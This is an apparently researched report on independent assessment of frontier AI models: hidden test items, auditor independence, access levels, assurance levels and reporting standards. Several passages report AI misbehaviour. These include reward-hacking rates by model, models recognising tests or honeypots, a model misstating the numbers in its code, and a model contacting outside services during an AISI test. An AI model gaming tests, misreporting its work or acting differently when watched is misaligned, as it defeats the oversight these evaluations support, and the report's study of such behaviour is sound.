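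Both results are a problem for anyone who publishes a rubric online, because the rubric describes exactly what the test measures and is likely to end up in the training data of later models. If knowing the objective changes behaviour as much as Hsu and Arnesen found, public criteria could distort test scores even when no test item has leaked.

Assessors can make agents less likely to recognise a test by giving them realistic data and tools that respond consistently, since inconsistencies can reveal the test. They can also measure how recognition affects behaviour by running the same items with and without a line that reveals the test, as peralice did, and publishing both numbers. Comparing behaviour in tests with behaviour in real use is the most direct check, but it requires the developer's logs.

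### Three tests with hidden items

NIST, the US government's standards institute, runs one of the newest programmes with hidden items. The nonprofit consortium MLCommons and the security company Gray Swan run two others.

| Programme | Public | Secret | Who could check the items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Technology Evaluation (NIST) | Tasks, metrics, and each model's scores with their uncertainty | The test data | NIST and whoever supplied the data |
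| AILuminate (MLCommons) | Hazard categories, grading standard, some practice items | The official items and the models that grade the replies | MLCommons |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker (Gray Swan) | What each benchmark measures, results by model and environment, a log of changes | The test items | Gray Swan |

NIST's design offers the strictest secrecy. Under its July road map (NIST, 2026), outside organisations supply data that nobody else can obtain, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests in a sequestered environment. A subject expert who is neither the assessor nor the developer therefore knows the items and could notice a bad one. The programme is still tiny. It started with three tests and one model's results, and NIST aims to reach hundreds of tests. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists the initial tasks, which all involve analysing images, in quantum science,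 genomics and public safety. They measure how well a model performs, so for now the programme is more useful to safety assessors as a template than as a source of safety results.

AILuminate, which MLCommons launched in December 2024, tests the safety of AI systems across twelve categories of hazard, such as violent crime, child sexual exploitation and suicide. Its public standard describes which replies count as violations in each category. MLCommons wrote 24,000 test items for the first version, kept half hidden for official tests and set aside the other half for practice. It published a tenth of the practice items online. Developers can therefore practice for the test, but a model tuned too closely to the practice items should score lower on the official test than on the practice one.

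Its grades are mostly relative. A system is "Good" if it gives between half and one and a half times as many violating replies as a set of reference models, and "Poor" if it gives more than three times as many. This makes it easier to rotate test items, because assessors can run the reference models on the new items too, and a harder set will also raise their count of violations. But a "Good" system is only about as safe as the reference models, which may not be safe enough.

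Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which launched on 1 December 2026, has 17 benchmarks. The one on cheating (reward hacking) puts each agent through 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which it cheated. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. These are the rates for nine of the 20 models:

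| Model | Developer | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the ranking is far too large to be due to chance. The order of systems with similar scores is much less certain, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Each scenario counts for 4% of the score, so one faulty scenario that always marked Opus 5.5 as cheating and never marked Astra would account for the whole difference between them.

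Readers cannot rule that out, because they can download the results and report errors but cannot read the scenarios. Gray Swan is also working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks, and the tracker covers Nvidia's models, so readers will want to know whether Nvidia sees any of the items.

### Errors that secrecy hides

Faulty test items are common enough to worry about. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes a set of 8,993 tasks that a model wrote to train and measure cheating. Human reviewers found a problem that readers could not have seen from the final scores alone: 88% of the scenarios in which cheating was meant to be possible reliably worked as intended, but only 64% of those in which it was meant to be impossible did.

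Professional assessors make such mistakes too. *最新安全评估报告：GPT、Claude五款模型集体作弊* (茄子, 2026, in Chinese) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) set a model a hacking task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code that contacted internet services outside AISI's systems and set off a security alert. AISI checks its published capability results by hand, so it has a chance to catch a task like that before it affects a score. An assessor that relied on automatic grading might have recorded the task as a failure by the model.

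Faulty items do not always change a grade. Suppose 24 of Northgate's 200 disguised requests (12%) made no sense, and Wren got credit for refusing all of them. Without them, Wren would have refused 117 of 176, or 66%, which is still enough for a 2. But readers can make this calculation only if Northgate looks for faulty items and publishes how many it found.

Grading errors are harder to spot, because the grader is often another model. When peralice ran a broader set of cheating tests, the grader marked a few of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating. These seemed to be grading mistakes because the model looked so honest, but closer inspection showed that the grader was right. The model had claimed that its solutions used slightly different numbers from the ones in its code. Only someone who could read both the claim and the code could have discovered this.

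The results of those tests also differ from Gray Swan's. peralice found cheating rates of roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 10% for Fable 5.2, but the two models tie on Gray Swan's tracker. peralice suspects that Fable 5.2 has mainly become better at spotting honeypots, in which case the choice of scenarios would matter a great deal. The two groups may also define cheating differently. Nobody can settle this without comparing the test items.

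### Making hidden tests checkable

The easiest remedy is to fix the criteria before testing and publish a dated copy. The international network's guide recommends defining precisely in advance what an evaluation measures and what it leaves out. If Northgate had seen Wren's 70.5% before choosing a threshold, it could have found respectable reasons for either 70% or 75%, and Calder would have had a strong interest in which one it chose. The dated copy should also cover the number of items, the number of attempts, the treatment of faulty items and the definition of a refusal. Assessors will sometimes have to change these once they see real replies. The guide advises them to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

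Assessors should also check automatic grading against human judgement on a representative sample, and publish how often the two agree. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, did this for cheating on programming problems. A language model acting as judge was highly effective in clear cases, and adding hidden test cases improved detection very little. Many disputes, however, are about unclear cases. In one example published by Gray Swan, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using. Some readers would call that carelessness rather than cheating, and they can argue the point only because Gray Swan described the case.

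The errors that human reviewers can find depend on which replies they read. NIST had people confirm every case of successful cheating that its automatic tool found in old test records. This removes false alarms but does not reveal the cases that the tool missed. AISI also ran its monitor on examples of cheating that staff had found by hand, to estimate how many it misses. It treats its published rates as lower bounds. If a monitor catches 80% of real cheating, raises no false alarms and flags 8% of runs, the true rate is about 10%.

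Outsiders can check a test's quality directly by inspecting published sample items, provided the assessor draws them at random. If 5% of the items in a large test are faulty, a random sample of 60 will contain at least one faulty item about 95% of the time, so a clean sample is decent evidence that the rest are sound. A hand-picked sample only illustrates what the items look like. Either way, the published items can't be reused for testing.

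An assessor gives up less by publishing retired items, because it no longer needs them. Calder already has Northgate's first 400 items, so Northgate would lose little by releasing those that would not help a fraudster. Readers could then see whether the disguises were realistic and regrade Wren's replies themselves. However, they would be checking last year's test, and developers would learn more about the format of the next one from every release.

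Some test items, such as detailed requests for help with a biological weapon, are too dangerous ever to publish. An assessor can let a second outsider read the whole set in confidence, and cryptographic methods can prove some facts about the results without revealing the items. Developers' own tests need an outside reader too. The research group Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) that its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing the scope and quality of the company's internal alignment tests, and will report to the public as well as to the company.

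## Choosing the assessor and setting its access

An assessor is useful to the public only if it can see enough to find problems and is free to report them. In most assessments of frontier AI, the developer influences both. It often picks the assessor, sometimes pays it, and nearly always decides what the assessor may look at.

### How independence fails

Suppose Calder chose Northgate from several candidates, pays its fee and can hire a different assessor next year. Each of these powers could raise Wren's grade even if nobody lies.

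Choosing the assessor can be enough to bias the published result, even when every assessor is honest. Suppose three honest assessors would each pass a weak product 30% of the time, because they write different test items and treat borderline replies differently. If Calder can commission a private trial from all three and publish the best result, and their results vary independently, it will get at least one pass about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent this kind of shopping.

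Payment matters most where the assessor has to use its judgement. Northgate is unlikely to falsify a count of log entries. But graders may disagree about dozens of Wren's replies, and if Calder provides a third of Northgate's income, Northgate has a reason to resolve those disagreements in Wren's favour.

The threat of losing access can put pressure on unpaid assessors too. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it free use of their models, and it can't study their internal systems without an invitation. There is no public sign that this dependence has softened METR's reports, and its conclusion that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own warning threshold reflected badly on the company. But readers would find it hard to tell if a report had been softened.

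The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims rely entirely on tests run by developers or by assessors they select. This is nearly true of assessments that need non-public information, but not of tests of released models.

All of these pressures have occurred together in other industries. Vale hired the Brazilian arm of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, which certified in September 2018 that Vale's mining dam near Brumadinho was stable. The dam collapsed four months later and killed 270 people. Prosecutors allege that Vale had earlier dropped another firm that would not certify the dam. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility.

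### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether these incentives change what auditors report comes from industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants in the most polluting industries there have to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator on 473 plants.

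About half the plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technicians then repeated a random sample of each auditor's measurements, a step known as back-checking. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust). The back-checks put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, though there was no reason to expect real emissions to cluster there.

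The new arrangement made auditors about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from better incentives rather than better auditors. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk of action by the regulator.

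### How far the results carry over to AI

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so nobody knows how much each contributed. This is a problem for AI assessment, where some of these measures would be much easier to copy than others.

Back-checks are the easiest. A second assessor could re-examine a random 60 of the 300 log entries that Northgate checked at Calder. If 5% of the entries were wrong, this would very probably turn up at least one mistake. However, the second assessor would need the same access as Northgate and, for the fraud tests, the same version of Wren, which Calder may have replaced by then. A contract for the first assessment should therefore require the developer to keep the tested version available.

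Assessors could be paid from a central fund if someone set one up. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse to handle both funding and accreditation. *toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a proposal on an online forum, adds that no assessor should depend on any one funder and that AI companies should have no seats on an assessor's board. Tech Policy Press' *a plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose ai* takes Germany's TÜV inspection bodies as its model. The role of one of these bodies, TÜV SÜD, at Brumadinho shows that such an inspector can still fail when the client hires it.

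Random assignment would be hardest, because there are few assessors and they specialise. SecureBio tests for biological risks, Apollo Research for covert scheming by models, and Irregular for cyberattacks. If only one or two organisations can do a job, a lottery between them achieves little. It might work better to draw individual reviewers from a shared pool, or to choose at random which of the developer's claims they check.

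AI also has no equivalent of Gujarat's legal limit for each pollutant, which meant that a second measurement could expose a false report. Two assessors could honestly disagree about whether Anthropic crossed a warning threshold. AI lacks a regulator like Gujarat's too, which received every report and could punish the plant. The experiment is strong evidence that auditors report differently when the client stops choosing and paying them, but we can't use the 80% figure to predict how large the effect would be for AI.

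### AEF-1, the assessors' own standard

Assessors have started to write rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025, with a checklist. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. SecureBio, which helped to write AEF-1, explains how it applies each of the standard's five parts.

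- **Access and resources.** AEF-1 requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". SecureBio asks for a version close to the one the developer will release, and for another without safety filters or safety training. If its access was inadequate, it says so in public.
- **Conflicts of interest.** Clause 2.2 rules out organisational or financial control by the developer. Clause 2.4 requires the assessor to disclose potential conflicts. These include equity stakes and, under 2.4(5), staff on the assessment who also work for the developer or a direct competitor. SecureBio lets some companies cover its costs but never accepts money that depends on the results.
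- **Analytic autonomy.** SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and writing of its public reports. Developers see a report early so that they can point out confidential business information.
- **Transparent methods and results.** SecureBio discloses which tests it ran, with which tools and settings, what they found, and which versions of the model it had and for how long.
- **Sensitive information.** SecureBio withholds hazardous material and protected intellectual property. A developer cannot use redaction to hide a poor result, and SecureBio states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

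These are minimum conditions, and some current practice falls short of what SecureBio describes. METR (2026) drafted the summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic could then edit the text, and METR signed off on the final version. METR disclosed this, so readers can allow for it, but they can't tell what, if anything, Anthropic changed.

*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter the AI Evaluator Forum published in September 2026, calls for assessors who work inside a developer to have full editorial control. It also says that frontier developers should not own or govern these assessors, give them other significant business, or pay them according to what they find.

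The rules on conflicts of interest have drawn the sharpest criticism. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that clause 2.4(5) covers only people who work for the assessor and the developer at the same time, so it misses someone who left the developer last month or is about to join it. Citing METR's own disclosures, he reports that one member of METR's team at Anthropic had been discussing a job there. METR correctly answered "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment, so a reader who checked only that answer would have missed the talks. METR also credited a former OpenAI employee in its Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention the earlier job.

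Medical journals and societies have stricter rules. The journal *PNAS* treats any competing interest from the previous 48 months as relevant. American heart associations also count ties to a company whose product competes with the one under review, whereas clause 2.2 covers only control by the developer itself. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which OpenAI named as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule Goodfire out. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

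In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argued that the Forum's members are too close to the industry to be independent. Many get money from the same effective altruist donors, and staff move between them and the developers. The chief executive of Guidelight, a Forum member, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. These ties are a good reason for someone other than the Forum's members to write the rules on conflicts of interest, though they don't show that any particular finding is wrong.

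### Rules borrowed from company auditing

Financial auditors face tighter restrictions, many of which followed scandals. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. US law now bars audit firms from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

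It also imposes a cooling-off period. A firm may not audit a public company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm within the past year. Brundage and colleagues want similar periods for moves in both directions between developers and auditors. But many of the people who understand frontier models well enough to assess them learned how at a developer, and a four-year rule like that of *PNAS* would exclude a lot of them. The heart associations use a sensible compromise: people with a conflict may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. Under a similar rule, a former OpenAI engineer could help a team read OpenAI's logs without deciding the team's conclusions.

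Limits on income from one client would be harder to copy. The international ethics code for accountants requires extra safeguards when one public company provides more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years in a row, and after five such years the firm normally has to resign. Six developers have promised to hire an auditor under the White House Accord. If a firm worked only for those six and earned the same from each, each would provide 16.7% of its income. AI auditors would need other customers or a central fund to stay under the limit.

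Someone has to enforce these rules. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board registers the firms that audit public companies, inspects samples of their work and can fine or ban them. It gets most of its money from a levy on those companies, and the government's securities regulator approves its standards. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar nonprofit that could revoke the accreditation of AI auditors. Such a body wouldn't make every audit reliable. In recent years, the Board's inspectors have found serious deficiencies in roughly four in ten of the audits they reviewed, though they pick risky ones on purpose. The public knows about those deficiencies only because the Board inspects audits, and nobody does the same for AI.

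### Who counts as an auditor

Governments have begun to call for AI audits before anyone has decided who is qualified to do them. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) describes a state law that requires an audit by a profession that does not yet exist.

In November 2026, executives at two audit firms made a similar complaint about the White House Accord. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with work of very different quality. Her example is a firm that helped design a developer's safety controls, then agrees to a narrow scope and reports favourably on them. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties before work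 starts, and independent review of the assessor's work. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), also asks for rules, partly to protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

Both firms would probably gain from such rules. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, and an accreditation requirement would bring it customers and keep out some competitors. That is a reason to scrutinize the remedy, but the gap is real. Tom Wheeler, who writes for the Brookings Institution and has no audit firm to promote, also objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the Accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

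Accreditation would have to cover two kinds of skill. Desai notes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers might exploit them, while assurance professionals know how to examine a company's controls and records. Few organisations have both. Brundage and colleagues suggest tiered certificates with endorsements for specialities, and would let firms subcontract or form consortia. Northgate could then hold an endorsement for testing chatbots and bring in a security firm to examine how Calder protects Wren's weights. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* introduces a workshop that the EU's AI Office held on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators.

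A certificate can also give false reassurance. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people, or neglect the harms that affect people most. For example, if a certified auditor examined only catastrophic risks, Calder could advertise a clean result while its staff ignored users' complaints.

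### What each kind of access can reveal

Even a fully independent assessor will miss whatever its access doesn't let it examine. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that people tend to group together as "access": access to the model, information about it, and time.

An assessor with black-box access can only send requests and read the replies. This is enough to find many dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, but finding rare failures takes many requests. If Wren gives a harmful answer to a request once in 1,000 tries, Northgate would have to send that request about 3,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer. A strict limit on messages could rule that out.

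Partial access to the model's workings (grey-box access) can make the search much less work. A language model writes one token, or piece of a word, at a time, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. An assessor that can see these probabilities can multiply them to work out how likely a particular wording is. If the first three tokens of a harmful answer have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, Northgate can calculate that Wren will start its answer that way on average once in 1,000 tries, without waiting for it to happen. However, Northgate has to think of the wording first, and Wren may have many other ways to phrase the same answer.

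Some models write out their reasoning before answering. Reading it can help an assessor tell whether a model failed a task because it couldn't do it, refused to, or deliberately underperformed.

Full access to the weights (white-box access) lets an assessor study the model's internal activity and retrain it. Northgate could train Wren to stop refusing requests, then measure how much it would help someone who stole the weights. It could also look for internal signs that Wren had recognised a test. Charnock and colleagues expect white-box access to give the most accurate picture of risk. They suggest it for models that represent a step change in ability, and black-box access for minor updates.

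Checking a company's promises takes internal records, such as Calder's log of complaints. An assessor who reads internal documents can also correct a public account. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public in August 2026 with what METR read in private. Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2, and it thought it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. The public statement was arguably true, but it left readers more confident than Anthropic was that the figure was below 2.

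Staff can explain how a company really works, including habits that nobody writes down. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and studied internal data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Employees may worry in interviews about what their employer will hear, and records provide a check on what they say.

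The time available limits what an assessor can do with its access. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and Britain's AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR could query Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten working days, and it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR's later study of Anthropic's research lasted eleven weeks. Extra time also protects the developer, because a rushed assessor may mistake a fault in its own test for a dangerous ability.

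### What could leak

Developers' main argument for limiting access is that outsiders could leak or steal what they see. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts the dangers into seven categories. The report comes from RUSI, a British defence think tank, and Google supported the work.

| What the assessor gets | What could go wrong |
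|---|---|
| Outputs | Someone could collect enough replies to train a cheaper copy of the model, or find ways around its safeguards |
| Token probabilities | A rival could work out details of the model's size and design |
| Documents | Rivals could learn training methods, and attackers could learn where the filters are weak |
| A copy of the weights | A thief could run the whole model without its safeguards, and the developer could never get it back |
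| Permission to change the developer's own copy | A saboteur could plant a hidden flaw that affects every later user |
| Interviews and time on site | An assessor who works for several developers could carry know-how from one to another |

Careless account management makes all of these worse. An attacker might steal an assessor's password, or an account might stay open after the work is over. In 2025, thieves stole login tokens from Salesloft's Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce customer records, and used them to copy large amounts of data.

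Few of the report's examples involve an assessor. The closest is LLaMA, a model that Meta gave to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The full model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Meta had let the researchers download the weights, which an assessor rarely needs to do. An assessor can instead run its tests on the developer's machines or in a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment that limits what the assessor can see or take away.

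Charnock and colleagues list other precautions that are routine elsewhere, such as accounts that expire automatically, records of who opened which file, and reading rooms for the most sensitive papers. These take staff time, and a long assessment can delay a release. But with them in place, developers have a much weaker case for withholding a complaints log from an assessor than for withholding a copy of the weights.

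### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers of a summary need a quick way to tell a brief test from a deep investigation. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. Recent assessments give a rough idea of the cost. If a skilled assessor costs $6,000 a week, including overheads, three people on a three-week study like Northgate's would cost $54,000. At the same rate, METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, would cost $165,000 for one subject, so similar work on all four kinds of risk would cost about $660,000. The times and costs in the table are based on these examples,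 not on figures from Brundage and colleagues.

| Level | Time | Access | Can detect | Can miss | Staff cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks | Some non-public information, mostly as the company presents it | Flaws in a particular system | Problems elsewhere in the company, and whatever it leaves out | About $50,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | More internal records and staff, with less reliance on the company's word | Company-wide weaknesses, and claims that its own records contradict | Careful concealment | About $700,000 |
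| AAL-3 | No example yet | The full range of relevant systems and processes | Most failures, including ones that involve several teams | The most determined deception | Unknown |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Enough to check the company's information independently | Any deception large enough to change the conclusions | Minor deception, and risks nobody knows to look for | Unknown |

Only the first two levels are feasible now, because the higher ones need research into methods that do not exist yet. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the best existing practice as of January 2026 and recommend it for all frontier developers, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. METR's work at Anthropic later in 2026 probably came close to AAL-2 in depth, but it covered one subject rather than the whole company.

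That example shows a weakness in the scheme, which combines depth, breadth and time in a single number even though they can vary separately. METR's study looks like AAL-2 on one measure and AAL-1 on another. Charnock and colleagues describe each kind of access separately, which is more informative but harder to fit in a headline.

A level can also mislead people who take it for a grade, because it describes how thorough the audit was, not how well the company did. Calder could truthfully advertise that it had "completed an AAL-2 audit" even if the audit found serious failures. To prevent this, an assessor could contractually require the developer to include the main findings whenever it mentions the level.

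AAL-4 may never be fully achievable, because the auditor would have to show that a company has no important secrets left. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing power, so an auditor that could account for all of a company's chips could largely rule out a hidden model. But it would have no similar way to rule out a conversation in which an executive tells the safety team to drop a concern.

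Brundage and his co-authors also have interests of their own. Brundage works for AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, and his many co-authors include people from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and UL Solutions, all of which could get more work if developers adopted the paper's scheme. Desai, whose firm would also benefit, warns that if audits become too expensive, smaller developers will go without. OpenAI could easily afford $700,000 for an AAL-2 audit, but a company like Calder might not be able to.

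## What a published summary should contain

Most people will see only the summary of an assessment. It can mislead them even if every sentence is true, because readers fill gaps with the assumptions that seem most natural. If Northgate published only "Wren scored 2 out of 4 for refusing to help with fraud", many readers would assume that the score applies to the Wren they use today and that Calder had no say in the wording.

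### What readers assume when an item is missing

| Item in the summary | What readers could wrongly assume without it |
|---|---|
| System version and test dates | The result covers the current version |
| Scope and exclusions | A good fraud score means Wren also gives safe medical advice |
| Rubric used, with its date | Northgate set a demanding standard before it saw any results |
| Access given and refused | Northgate looked everywhere it wanted to |
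| Assurance level | Three weeks of work deserves as much confidence as a year |
| Conclusions | A long list of faults means that Wren failed, or a short one that it passed |
| Reservations | Northgate was sure |
| Number and severity of findings | "Some issues" means a few small ones |
| What Calder has fixed | Calder has repaired everything on the list |
| Calder's objections | Calder accepts every finding |
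| Who could edit the text | Northgate chose every word |
| When the conclusion expires | The result stays true until someone publishes a new one |

A careful summary can show in a few words which models its conclusion covers. In November 2026, METR wrote that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's "July 15th models" were low. The date and the past tense show that the conclusion applies to models from nearly four months earlier, not to whatever Anthropic was running when the review came out.

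A published summary should give the reason for anything excluded from the assessment. Brundage and colleagues give three examples of reasons: the assessor lacked the resources, the risk did not apply, or the developer denied access. If Calder had refused to hand over its log of user reports, a summary that said only "we did not assess complaint handling" would be true but would hide the refusal, which readers would probably care about more than the missing assessment.

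A summary should define its severity labels. Suppose Wren once wrote a frightening letter to a debtor. The harm could be serious, but one letter would not change Wren's fraud score. An assessor who grades findings by their effect on the overall conclusion would therefore call it minor, and without a definition, readers might wrongly take that to mean harmless.

"Fixed" is just as ambiguous. It could mean that Calder told Northgate about a patch, or that Northgate attacked the patched version with new test items and failed to get through. Only the retest is good evidence that the patch works.

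Developers' objections are sometimes right. If Calder argues that 24 of the disguised requests made no sense, readers need both the objection and Northgate's answer to judge the score. Brundage and colleagues propose recording a company's responses and, where appropriate, including them in the final audit record.

The summary should also disclose any power Calder had over the text, even if Calder never used it. An assessor who knows that the developer can block publication may soften a draft without being asked to.

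An expiry date is useful but not sufficient, because Calder could replace Wren's filters the day after the summary appears. Brundage and colleagues want conditions attached to each finding, and these would therefore include the model version, the safety configuration and how the system is deployed. They acknowledge that nobody has yet agreed how large a change must be to count.

### Two reporting standards

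Brundage and colleagues list what the report of a company-wide audit should contain. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is narrower and much more detailed. It sets out 28 criteria for reporting how well a model does on question sets about chemical and biological weapons. Developers usually publish these results in their own system cards, and the criteria are meant to let outsiders judge how much the results are worth.

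| What readers might ask | Brundage and colleagues | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Which version, with which safeguards on? | Yes, as conditions for the conclusion to stay valid | Yes, and whether it matches the released version |
| What did the work leave out, and why? | Yes | Only the limits of each test |
| How certain are the results? | An assurance level and any reservations | Confidence intervals and the number of runs |
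| How many test items were there, and what are they like? | No specific requirement | Yes, with an example |
| How well do human experts do? | No | Yes, or a reason for not comparing |
| What evidence would have changed the conclusion? | No | Yes |
| What should the developer fix? | Yes | No |
| Did anyone disagree? | Yes, the company's responses where appropriate | Yes, notable disagreements over the results |
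| How long will the conclusion last? | Until its conditions change | A forecast for the next three to six months |

Neither list includes who could edit the text or whether fixes worked. However, Brundage and colleagues separately want assessments to meet AEF-1, which covers limits on publication.

They also differ in how much they would make public. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the board and relevant executives, and sometimes to a regulator. The public would get a standardised summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions. Northgate could meet that minimum with "fraud requests only, AAL-1, adequate", but a bank reading that could not tell whether Wren had failed 5 times in 200 or 59 times in 200. STREAM requires everything to be in one public document. A developer that leaves out sensitive details can still get credit if an independent body has seen them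 and vouches for them.

A summary can show part of a test question even when the full text would be dangerous to publish. In an invented example, McCaslin and colleagues black out the name of a germ and the laboratory steps, but keep the question's structure and the approximate length of each missing passage. They add that the question ranks in the 54th percentile for difficulty, so readers know its difficulty is typical.

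STREAM's main limitation is that it covers only the quality of reporting. A developer could satisfy every criterion with a badly designed test of a dangerous model, as long as the report gave outsiders enough information to notice. The first version also excludes red-teaming, in which people try to defeat a system's safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps real people.

Small omissions can change how readers interpret a score. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test on which OpenAI reported the same score, 59%, for its o3 model and the older o1. A reader of OpenAI's report could reasonably have concluded that o3 knew no more virology than o1. But OpenAI had used a version in which each question has a single correct answer. When the test's creators later ran a harder version, which requires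 selecting every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, and found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three of six tests and might have matched them on the rest. (On one test, the experts had taken a harder version.)

Three people who had helped to write the STREAM rubric graded three developers' reports from spring 2025 against it, though it hadn't yet come out. Counting alternative criteria once, 16 of the 23 criteria were met at least partly by at least one report. None of the reports met the other seven, which included giving an example question and stating what would have proved the conclusion wrong. Although the graders were using their own rubric, two of them scored most tests independently, and they invited the companies to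 object.

A summary of an outside assessment needs to be as broad as Brundage and colleagues' list and, for each important number, as detailed as STREAM. For Wren's fraud score, that means reporting at least the number of requests, how Northgate graded them, an example and the uncertainty.

### What "we found no failures" supports

Suppose Northgate also sends Wren 300 requests for other customers' personal data, and Wren refuses them all. If Wren's true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 refusals in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the test can't confidently rule out:

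p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

If Wren really failed 1% of the time, about one 300-trial test in twenty would still show no failures, so 1% is called the 95% upper bound on its failure rate. When a test shows no failures, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

The true rate may be far below 1%, or even zero, but the test is also consistent with a rate of almost 1%, which would mean nearly 10,000 failures in a million such requests. To show with the same confidence that Wren fails less than once in a million requests, Northgate would need about three million trials without a failure.

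A single failure in the 300 trials would have raised the bound only to about 1.6%, so zero failures and one failure are similar evidence, even though they make very different headlines.

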